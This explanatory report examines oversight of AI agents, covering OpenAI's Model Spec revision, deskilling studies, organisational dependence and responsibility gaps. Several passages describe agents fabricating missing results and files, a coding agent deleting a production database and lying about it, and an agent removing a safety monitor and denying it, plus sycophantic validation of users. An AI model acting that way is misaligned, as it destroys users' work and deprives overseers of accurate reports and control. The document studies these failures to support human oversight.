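One example in the Model Spec closely resembles the case of the bookkeeper and the forged email. As KIberblick describes it, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. In the harmful version, the agent pays the new account and mentions the change in its weekly report, when the money may be impossible to recover.

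The rule behind this example concerns side effects. GPT needs explicit and specific permission before it burdens the user far more than the request implied, or affects other people in ways that go beyond social norms, according to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞 that compares the October text with the August version. The word "specific" matters to a supervisor because a general instruction to get the payments out by Friday would presumably not cover a payment to an account that nobody has verified.

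However, OpenAI does not want the model to pause before every step. Its March explanation lists the considerations that applied at the time: minimising irreversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the goal, avoiding bad surprises and preferring steps that someone can undo. The model had to balance these against finishing the task quickly.

The October revision also lets users explicitly waive the rule on side effects. In August the rule was at the "root" level, which no instruction can override, and it is now at the "user" level. Mowshowitz regrets this, although according to the AI model he consulted, the change makes no functional difference, given what users could already permit. It could matter inside a company, because the employee who can waive a safeguard may also be under pressure to meet a deadline. Developers' instructions outrank users', so a company that builds its own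 payment agent can require confirmation of new bank details and prevent the bookkeeper from switching that requirement off.

OpenAI also tells GPT to treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a test or a simulation, unless someone has explicitly said otherwise. Without this rule, an agent that mistook a live payment system for a practice one might not pause before acting. Mowshowitz wonders why the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects are just as real.

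A developer can put part of the pause before a risky step outside the model. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that work this way. Users define what an agent may do alone, and a separate check runs before it acts, so the supervisor doesn't depend entirely on the agent to recognise a risky step.

### When to act and when to ask

Taken together, OpenAI's guidance draws the boundary roughly as follows:

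| Situation | Conduct OpenAI asks for |
|---|---|
| The request leaves out ordinary details | Fill them in and carry on |
| The request has several plausible meanings | Cover all of them if possible, otherwise state the assumption or ask |
| An action would have serious effects that the request did not imply | Get explicit and specific permission first |
| The user might regret the request on reflection | Raise the point, then leave the decision to the user |
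| An authorised person orders a pause or stop | Comply, even when confident that the order is wrong |

Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, whereas the constitution emphasises character and virtue, and he thinks the October revision may have widened the gap. A company can test fairly easily whether an agent follows a rule, for example by sending it a hundred invoices with changed bank details and counting how many it queries. Relying on character leaves more to the model's judgement, which may work better for problems nobody foresaw but makes the agent harder to predict. OpenAI wants good judgement too, so the difference is one of emphasis, and a company cannot tell from it whose agents ask at the right moments.

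Rules also help least in borderline cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Changed bank details are a well-known sign of fraud, but it's harder to say what an agent should do with an invoice 15% above the usual amount from a supplier that has recently raised its prices.

An agent that asks about everything uses up the attention its supervisor needs for the important questions. Suppose a change of bank details on a $20,000 payment has a 2% chance of being fraudulent. If the bookkeeper responds to the agent's question by phoning the supplier 80% of the time, and the call always exposes any fraud, the question saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $20,000 = $320. Now suppose the agent also asks thirty questions a day about date formats and file names, and the bookkeeper gets into the habit of clicking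 "yes". If the bookkeeper now phones only 20% of the time, the same question saves an average of $80. The trivial questions have cost an average of $240 on this one payment, plus the time spent answering them. These figures are invented, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment did become less attentive as prompts accumulated.

Stating an assumption and carrying on is a good compromise when someone can easily undo the step. For example, the agent can note that it took "last quarter" to mean July to September, and the supervisor can correct this without being interrupted by a question. This works only if the supervisor reads the note, so it is better to ask before an irreversible step. According to dig.watch, most agent actions in Anthropic's data were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction had irreversible consequences, such as messages sent to people outside the organisation.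 An agent that recognised those actions could probably ask about every one of them without asking often.

### Reporting what went wrong

Suppose a lawyer asks an agent to summarise the termination clauses in forty contracts, and one file won't open. The agent helps the lawyer supervise its work if it summarises the other thirty-nine and names the missing one. It hinders the lawyer if it makes up the fortieth summary from what such contracts usually contain, because the report then looks more complete and a lawyer who reads it carefully will find nothing wrong with it.

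Researchers have observed this behaviour and call it agentic upward deception because the agent misleads the person who assigned the work. Mitchell and colleagues report that agents facing obstacles in their environment sometimes gave unsupported results, replaced sources they couldn't reach, or fabricated files. These findings show that agents can conceal failed work, but not how often they do so in an ordinary office, where files usually open and sources are usually available.

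There are also cases from outside the laboratory. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 news report about a coding agent that wiped a company's production database and then gave a false account of it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its own agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Single incidents can't establish a rate either, but both agents had done something a supervisor urgently needed to know about.

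An agent's report can mislead without anything like an intention to deceive. Agents sometimes invent tools that don't exist, call real tools with the wrong settings or misstate what a tool returned. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Yin and colleagues which found that efforts to improve models' reasoning made these errors more common. Reading the agent's written reasoning does not reliably reveal them, because that reasoning does not always reflect what produced the action. It is safer for the supervisor to compare the report with something the agent did not write, such as the bank's record of payments.

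The new Model Spec prohibits this conduct. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI added a root-level principle on supporting human oversight and correction. GPT must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and must not hide or falsify relevant information, or directly or indirectly evade monitoring. If it notices signs of dangerous or hidden behaviour, it should report them through legitimate channels. The August version told GPT not to aim to avoid shutdown but had no separate principle of this kind.

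### Stating confidence

An agent can direct a supervisor's limited attention to the right places by saying how confident it is in each result. Suppose an agent extracts the rent from 200 leases and gets 10 wrong. It marks 20 leases as uncertain, including 8 of the 10 it got wrong. A property manager who checks those 20, and recognises every error, catches 8. If the agent had presented all 200 figures with equal confidence, the manager would have had to check about 160 at random to catch as many.

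Uninformative warnings are worse than none if the manager relies on them. If the agent had marked 20 leases at random, checking them would catch one error on average, and the manager would probably treat the other 180 as safe.

OpenAI defines honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model should also approach questions objectively by default, and should not adopt a point of view merely because it expects the user to like it. A property manager who mentions that the owner is hoping for good news should get the same list of doubtful leases as one who doesn't.

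Users also take confidence from things the agent never presented as evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people treated a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. The physicians who used CORA reacted to citations in much the same way. An agent can therefore mislead a supervisor about its reliability without making a false statement about it.

### Help that users like

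OpenAI describes human agency as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and it wants GPT to strengthen that ability. If a request conflicts with a user's stated wish to learn a skill, GPT should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the work and doing it together. A trainee accountant who wants to learn to reconcile accounts would get that choice before the agent reconciled them. 日本時事新聞 adds that GPT must not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, so if a colleague only wants the accounts reconciled, GPT should reconcile them.

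The same approach applies if a user seems about to act against their own earlier wishes. In one Model Spec example, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants to order a cake. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait. Placing the order at once and refusing outright both count as violations. If a manager had asked an agent to hold back angry emails, the agent would presumably ask the same question before sending one.

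Users' satisfaction is an unreliable guide to whether an agent supports their judgement in this way. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues of real conversations with Claude. It found patterns of disempowerment, in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality, yet users rated those conversations favourably. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research that found that models validate users more often than people do when judging the same situations, and that users prefer and trust the more flattering models.

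These studies concern conversations, and a supervisor who delegates invoices may be less open to flattery than someone seeking personal advice. A bad payment also shows up in the accounts eventually, whereas a distorted belief may never be clearly tested. But the bookkeeper rates the agent's work before the bad payment shows up.

### The approval feedback loop

Favourable ratings of poor help do more harm if developers train the next model on them. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired reviewers approve work because its summary reads well, and the developer counts those approvals as successes and trains on them. Later models then write more confident summaries and simpler plans and interrupt less often, which makes their work easier to approve and harder to judge. This happens whenever approval doesn't reliably indicate correct work, even if no one intends it.

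An invented example shows how the reviewer's tiredness could change what training rewards. An agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and reviewers approve 98% of its correct work. An alert reviewer approves 20% of the wrong work if the report is clumsy and 30% if it is fluent. For a tired reviewer, the figures are 50% and 90%. The original agent writes clumsy reports when its work is wrong, and the developer could improve either the work or the reports. The overall approval rates would be:

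| Agent | Alert reviewer | Tired reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 90.2% | 93.2% |
| Half as many errors, same reports | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| Same number of errors, fluent reports | 91.2% | 97.2% |

With alert reviewers, the developer gains more approval by halving the errors. With tired ones, it gains more by polishing the reports.

Experiments have shown that attention falls as approval requests accumulate, and that people mistake fluency and citations for accuracy. The example also assumes that tiredness makes people more susceptible to fluent writing, which is plausible but lacks evidence.

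Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and they often evaluate agents in use by completion rates and signs of user disapproval, so careless approvals could affect training. Mitchell and her co-authors raise the possibility that developers treat routine approvals of an agent's actions as evidence of good work ("If such approvals are treated as evidence of success"), but they don't show that any developer does so.

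The claim that later agents become harder to judge is conjecture, and the researchers who proposed this loop call it "potential". The closest parallel is flattery in chatbots, which users reward with better ratings and more trust, but this doesn't show that agents learn to write reports that discourage checking. Mitchell and colleagues go further and suggest that an agent able to predict what its supervisor won't inspect could confine problems to those areas. The research on concealed failures makes this worth taking seriously, though an agent can fabricate a missing file without predicting what its supervisor will check.

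One objection is that developers can weaken the loop by rewarding correct results, for example by running tests on code or counting a payment as a success only once the supplier has confirmed it. Mitchell and colleagues accept that training on human preferences can be useful, provided someone audits the approvals against independent measures of how well people are supervising. Professional work that has no quick test of correctness, such as writing a legal opinion, would remain the most exposed to the loop.

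Developers are also replacing some human feedback with feedback from other AI models. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a further weakening of human correction. It could equally weaken the loop they describe, because a tired reviewer's approval matters less if fewer human approvals enter training. The effect would depend largely on whether fluent reports also sway the AI graders.

Researchers could test the conjecture by planting the same errors in work by successive versions of an agent, letting each version write its own report, and checking whether equally rested reviewers catch fewer errors with the newer versions.

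## How people lose skills and organisations become dependent too early

Even a rested supervisor who receives an honest report can miss an agent's mistake if they no longer know the work well enough to recognise it. They may also be unable to do the work themselves when the agent fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft, and researchers have begun to look for it in medicine and software. An organisation can also lose its ability to work without an agent as staff leave, written procedures go out of date and a process comes to rely on one supplier.

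### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In a mostly automated plant, the operator has to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. The psychologist Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Skills fade when people don't use them. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new operating level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After watching automatic controls for a long time, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. People learn how a process behaves largely by acting on it and seeing what happens, so a classroom course is a poor substitute for practice.

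The person who takes over also knows less about what is going on. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in suddenly can't do that. Something has probably gone wrong by then, so a person whose skills have declined has to handle a situation that takes more skill than usual.

Suppose a bookkeeper's agent has matched every invoice for a year, then stops at invoices from two regular suppliers that have merged. Both have billed for what may be the same delivery, and one has new bank details. If the bookkeeper had handled these suppliers every week, they would remember what each usually delivered and whom to call. After a year of only approving batches, they have to work it out from the records on the day the payment is due.

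The bookkeeper gets more practice when the agent needs help more often. Bainbridge pointed out that frequent alarms give an operator plenty of experience. Similarly, an agent that hands over ten awkward invoices a day keeps the bookkeeper in practice, perhaps better than routine matching did, but one invoice every three months is not enough. The most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may therefore require the most investment in staff training.

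Bainbridge drew on earlier research rather than a new experiment, and wrote about work in which minutes or even seconds can matter. A bookkeeper, by contrast, usually has time to look something up or ask a colleague. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that overseeing agents weakens the abilities needed to do it, but much of the evidence they cite comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation.

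### Endoscopists with and without AI

The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so clinics judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen, though these systems are not agents, since the doctor takes every action. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date.

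The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI system arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. This fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The literature search for *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI.

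However, AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no record of that time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

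The results with AI switched on add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, no better than they had done unaided before the system arrived. Haste or a different mix of patients would lower the figures both with and without AI, but so would a general loss of attention, so this comparison doesn't show which was responsible. The fall in unaided detection was also very uneven, at 15.1 points among the five women and 2.9 among the fourteen men. The women had started much higher, and both groups ended at 22.4%, so part of the fall may have occurred because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

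In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, so the Norwegian percentages below are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

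| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors did better with AI, and after it was removed neither group differed significantly from its starting level. But the Norwegians had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary and disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. If so, doctors at a hospital that gives up its system for good would recover their skills, but those who use AI regularly could still perform worse when it suddenly fails.

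The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss. Counting only larger growths would also miss a decline in spotting small ones. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any loss there may have been mostly in spotting less dangerous growths. Experienced doctors may well get somewhat worse at working without AI while they use it regularly, but nobody has yet measured the effect well.

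### Skills people never acquire

A doctor who loses a skill can probably recover it with practice, and the decline is visible when compared with their past results. Someone who learns a job with AI from the start may never acquire the skill, and their employer has no results from before they used AI for comparison.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic. 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

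The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill that anyone who supervises a coding agent needs. Shen and Tamkin think that the programmers without the assistant learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' experience, so the problem isn't confined to beginners.

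Results varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | Participants | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
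| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Participants who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything to it, and scored 26 percentage points higher. The groups were tiny, though, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more with any tool.

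The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show what people would remember a month later. Participants were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to study. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because users spend less time working out what to ask, but they didn't test agents. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. An employer that schedules practice without AI may also have trouble enforcing it.

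*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found a similar difference. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the help didn't necessarily cause the gap. An employer who judged these people by their performance with AI would have overestimated how well they later did on their own.

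### The next generation of supervisors

An employer may therefore be unable to tell from AI-assisted work how much a junior employee has learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) makes the same point about competitive programmers, who can produce the same work whether they use AI to replace practice or to improve it. The study followed 10,419 users of an online practice site from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed a stronger pattern of AI use improved more slowly, except for those linked to two major competitions. This is probably because qualifying for these competitions takes real skill, which excludes people who use AI in place of practice. The link between AI use and slower improvement is only an association, but it suggests that a company could learn more about a trainee from a short test without AI than from months of assisted work.

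Junior staff often learn by doing routine work, which is also the easiest to give to an agent. A trainee bookkeeper who matches a few thousand invoices learns what each supplier normally charges and what an odd invoice looks like. If an agent does the matching, the trainee starts by supervising work they have never done.

Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack. Companies that supervise agents well today may likewise depend on senior staff who learned the work before there were agents, and might not notice this dependence until those people retire. Companies also have limited reason to pay for training when competitors can hire the people they train, so together they may train fewer people than they will need.

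Among organisations that used AI agents extensively, 29% expected to have fewer entry-level roles, according to *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025). Its survey for MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) covered 2,102 people in 116 countries. BCG sponsored the research, employs three of the five authors and sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits if executives feel they are falling behind.

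*The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of respondents who used AI at work said it had helped them develop new skills. They may be right, but those skills could include directing an agent, which people can learn without learning to do the agent's work themselves.

### From a successful pilot to dependence

In the MIT and BCG survey, conducted in spring 2025, 35% of organisations had adopted agents and another 44% planned to do so soon. 10% of respondents agreed that AI systems had decision-making authority in their organisation, but 35% expected this within three years. McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026 used a stricter measure, whether organisations were scaling up agents rather than just trying them. 40% of respondents in organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion reported that theirs was, up from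 27% a year earlier. In smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

People who answer such surveys can expect much more change than occurs. According to Tinkoff and colleagues, the share of people who predicted AI-related job cuts at their organisations in 2025 was about double the share who reported cuts a year later. The 35% figure for decision-making authority may also be too high.

A company can start to depend on an agent after it does a narrow task well. Kleppe, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission?*, also published by BCG, warn that companies often respond to such a success by giving the agent more autonomy or new abilities, perhaps without a full review. They don't say how often companies skip the review.

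Suppose a company tries out its invoice agent for three months while the bookkeeper still makes every payment. The agent handles 5,000 invoices without an error, including ten with new bank details. The company then lets it pay invoices under $1,000, later raises the limit to $20,000, and finally lets it update bank details. Each step looks small and 5,000 invoices look like plenty of evidence, but only ten of them bear on the last permission. If the agent's true error rate on a type of case is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ such cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that remains reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

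$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 0.06% for 5,000 cases and 26% for ten. If all ten changes of bank details were genuine, the company has also learned nothing about how the agent handles a forged one.

An organisation can also gain agents without deciding to. Ransbotham and colleagues observe that software suppliers add agent features to products their customers already use. Margery Connor, chief data and analytics officer at the oil company Chevron, told them that Chevron had standardised on a single supplier's platform, which gave more than half of its workforce access to AI tools and, by extension, to agents. Connor also said that new versions of models arrive "every couple of months". An agent may therefore be running on a different model a few months after a company reviewed it.

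Once an agent works well, keeping people who can do its job looks wasteful. Employees who used to match invoices, for example, move to other work or leave. The written procedure goes out of date because the agent follows its own instructions and nobody opens the document. Kleppe and colleagues recommend a plan for employees to take over if the company has to switch its agents off, but such a plan is little use without employees who know the work. Even an up-to-date procedure can't cover every possibility, as Bainbridge pointed out, so operators have to fill in the gaps.

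Meanwhile, the process becomes tied to one supplier's model. The company writes instructions that suit this model and connects the model to its own systems. Another model may interpret the same instructions differently, so changing supplier means testing the whole process again. Until it switches, the company must accept the supplier's price rises, outages and decisions to withdraw a model. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had already constrained their use of AI.

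Companies can reduce this dependence. The software company SAP built a central hub that can connect its business applications to different language models. This makes switching models technically easier, but someone still has to check the agent's work with the new model. Agents can also replace one kind of dependence with another. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because coding agents let them build it themselves. These organisations depend less on a software supplier, but their staff may be unable to maintain the code without an agent.

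### Commonwealth Bank restores 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. It reversed the decision in August, after the Finance Sector Union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank conceded that workloads had increased and that the roles were not redundant, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), Investing.com's account of an Australian Financial Review report. The bank also confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the jobs unnecessary (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*).

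Commonwealth Bank of Australia claimed that its bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, which the Finance Sector Union disputed, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders answering phones. Both claims could be true if the bot handled 2,000 calls a week while customers made several thousand more.

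Even the bank's figure looks too small to justify the cuts. If each call takes an employee ten minutes, 2,000 calls a week take about 333 hours, the work of roughly nine full-time employees. To account for 45 jobs, each call would have to take about 50 minutes. The bank may have counted other savings, but a rough calculation like this would have shown that the reduction in calls alone did not justify the cuts.

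The bank reversed course within weeks, so it could still offer the affected staff the choice to stay. A year later, it would probably have had to recruit and train replacements. The case is small, and there is no sign that the phone bot involved had the wide permissions of an agent. It became public because a union fought the job cuts. Other companies may have restored jobs quietly or never noticed a decline in service, so public reversals are a poor guide to how common the mistake is.

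### The case for moving early

Waiting also has drawbacks, because an AI system may help people do better work. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial with 795 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they did not. If these results held elsewhere, a clinic that put off buying the system would find adenomas in about 125 fewer of every 1,000 similar patients it examined.

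A gain of this size can outweigh some loss of skill. Suppose regular use of AI lowers doctors' unaided detection rate by six points, as in Poland, from 46.6% to 40.6%. If the AI is available in a share $s$ of examinations, the overall rate is

$$59.1s + 40.6(1-s)$$

which exceeds the old 46.6% once $s$ is above about one third. A system that works 99% of the time would leave patients much better off despite the lost skill. The Polish figures give the opposite answer. Doctors there found adenomas less often with AI (25.3%) than they had without it before (28.4%), so no amount of availability would make up for the loss.

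A clinic can't safely assume it will get the Danish result. The Danish and Norwegian trials used the same product, but experienced doctors benefited only in Denmark. Budzyń and colleagues add that such trials may exaggerate the benefit if doctors who regularly use AI do worse than usual on the patients they examine without it.

Some skills also become less useful, and keeping them takes time that people could spend on something else. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because syntax mistakes are easy to correct with an AI query or a web search. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. People in software jobs achieved verified success, such as code that passed its tests, in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for everyone else.

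Knowledge of the task made a bigger difference. Users who appeared to be novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those at intermediate level or above. When something went wrong, novices succeeded 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, and other users in 5% to 7%. Someone supervising an agent that writes Python for an accounting task may therefore not need to know Python, but probably does need to know accounting.

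Anthropic sells Claude Code, and an AI model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts. It rated expertise partly by whether users corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so a session that went badly might have made its user look less expert. The data also can't show how people will acquire the knowledge that mattered. Many of these experts presumably learned their subjects by doing the work themselves, and if Bainbridge is right, their successors will need to do some of it too.

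### When is it too early?

An organisation can reasonably be said to have become dependent too early if it relies on an agent for important work before it can detect the agent's failures, do the work without it for a stated period, and change supplier.

To detect failures, the company needs information that doesn't come from the agent, and it needs to know roughly how long a failure would take to show up there. It may spot a duplicate payment on its bank statement the next day, but it might not discover a payment to a fraudster until the real supplier complains a month later. If the agent pays $10,000 a day to newly added accounts, a fault that goes unnoticed for 30 days puts up to $300,000 at risk.

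The fallback period should be at least as long as it would take to repair or replace the agent. Suppose 400 invoices arrive each day, and the two remaining bookkeepers can each match 80 by hand. In an outage of ten working days, 4,000 invoices arrive and the bookkeepers match 1,600. The company can cope if no more than 1,600 are urgent and somebody can tell which ones. It should also check the bookkeepers' daily rate by having them work without the agent for a day, because people who have not matched invoices for a year may be slower than they remember.

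Some work needs no fallback. Bainbridge noted that a process can shut down automatically if this is easy and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to keep going. Similarly, a company can go two weeks without sending its newsletter but still has to pay its staff. Bainbridge advised against building a process if its failure would happen too fast for people to handle, have unacceptable consequences and be impossible to guard against automatically.

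To change supplier, the company needs its instructions, records and test cases in a form it can use elsewhere. It also needs to know roughly how long the change would take. If moving would take three months and its staff can cover for only two weeks, the company fails the test even though it has both a fallback and an alternative.

Meeting all three conditions costs money, and a company may sensibly accept less for work that matters little. Some dependence may also be justified when an agent clearly outperforms the staff. In that case the company should compare the gain from using the agent sooner with the damage from an outage the company can't cover, as in the colonoscopy calculation.

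### Exit plans for financial firms

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial businesses to plan for the loss of some technology suppliers. The Act covers contracts for information and communication technology services, which would normally include an AI agent provided online. Firms must have an exit strategy when the service supports a critical or important function, roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law.

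The firm has to plan for the supplier failing, the service deteriorating or the contract ending. It must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its service to clients. DORA requires a written exit plan that the firm tests sufficiently and reviews periodically. The firm must identify alternatives and work out how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. The contract must also require the old supplier to keep the service running for an adequate transition period. Before signing, the firm has to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already depends on that supplier for other important services.

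A bank whose agent screens payments for fraud would need two things to leave its supplier safely, past cases on which to test a replacement and people who could tell whether the replacement was catching the right payments. If it plans to bring the work back in-house, it needs enough people who can still screen payments themselves. DORA doesn't specify how much of the work employees must be able to do without AI, so the bank has to decide that itself when it writes and tests its exit plan.

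## Who is answerable when an agent acts

A company can prepare well for an agent's failure and still not know who should answer for it. Philosophers commonly hold that a person can be blamed for a harm only if they knew, or could have known, that their conduct might lead to it, and had enough control to prevent it. At work, control depends partly on authority. An employee who sees the danger and is able to stop the agent has little control in practice if only their boss is allowed to stop it.

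The bookkeeper whose agent paid a fraudster only partly met these conditions. They knew that forged emails exist, but the payment batch showed a familiar supplier's name. They could have phoned the supplier, but they may have had no authority to delay the batch if the finance director insisted that every batch go out by noon. The finance director had that authority but never saw the invoice. The agent's developer knew that forged emails can fool agents but had never heard of this supplier.

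### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame for a harm. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it will behave, and its operator can learn what to expect. A learning machine's behaviour comes partly from its training and experience, so neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict it. Blaming the machine makes no sense either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with the gap.

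In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the passengers. In Elish's metaphor, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

Matthias and Elish can both be right about the same accident, though their conclusions seem opposed, because Matthias asks who deserves blame and Elish describes who gets it. Even if nobody deserves the blame, a customer who has lost money still wants someone to answer for it, and the employee who clicked "approve" is the easiest person to find.

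The two ideas conflict over what an investigator should look for. In a true responsibility gap, nobody had enough knowledge and control to be held responsible, whereas in a moral crumple zone, someone further from the accident often had more of both than the person who took the blame. A company that says nobody could have foreseen what its agent did may be describing a gap or drawing attention away from its own earlier decisions.

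### Answering for the set-up

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can be answerable for an agent's act even if they neither foresaw it nor did anything wrong. The argument starts from the duties that come with a role, such as a driver's duty to guard against collisions or a surgeon's duty to guard against harm during operations. Someone who deploys an agent has a similar duty, but watching its every action would defeat the purpose of using it. They have to fulfil the duty mostly in advance, by setting the agent's purposes and limits, the considerations it should weigh and the points at which it must hand back to a person. Afterwards they review what the agent did and revise those instructions. When harm occurs, Baum and colleagues ask whether the instructions and supervision were good enough for the role, rather than whether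 anyone foresaw the particular act.

In one example, a research-group leader's agent handles dozens of emails an hour and declines low-priority meetings. Over time, it turns down enough requests from one student to cut the student off from supervision. No single refusal looks wrong, and the leader foresaw none of them. The student is still entitled to an explanation, even if the leader can't reconstruct how the agent made its decisions.

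A person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. The leader might justify the refusals by showing that other work was more urgent. Or she might admit that the instructions should have protected supervision meetings, but offer an excuse, such as a problem she could not reasonably have known about. She may deserve blame only if she can do neither.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply that the opportunity came earlier. A leader who tells the agent never to forward unpublished manuscripts is already responding to the danger of a leak, even if one later happens in a way she never imagined.

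They distinguish four situations:

| Situation | Who answers |
|---|---|
| The instructions and supervision were sound, but harm occurred anyway | The person in charge of the agent, who owes an explanation but deserves no blame |
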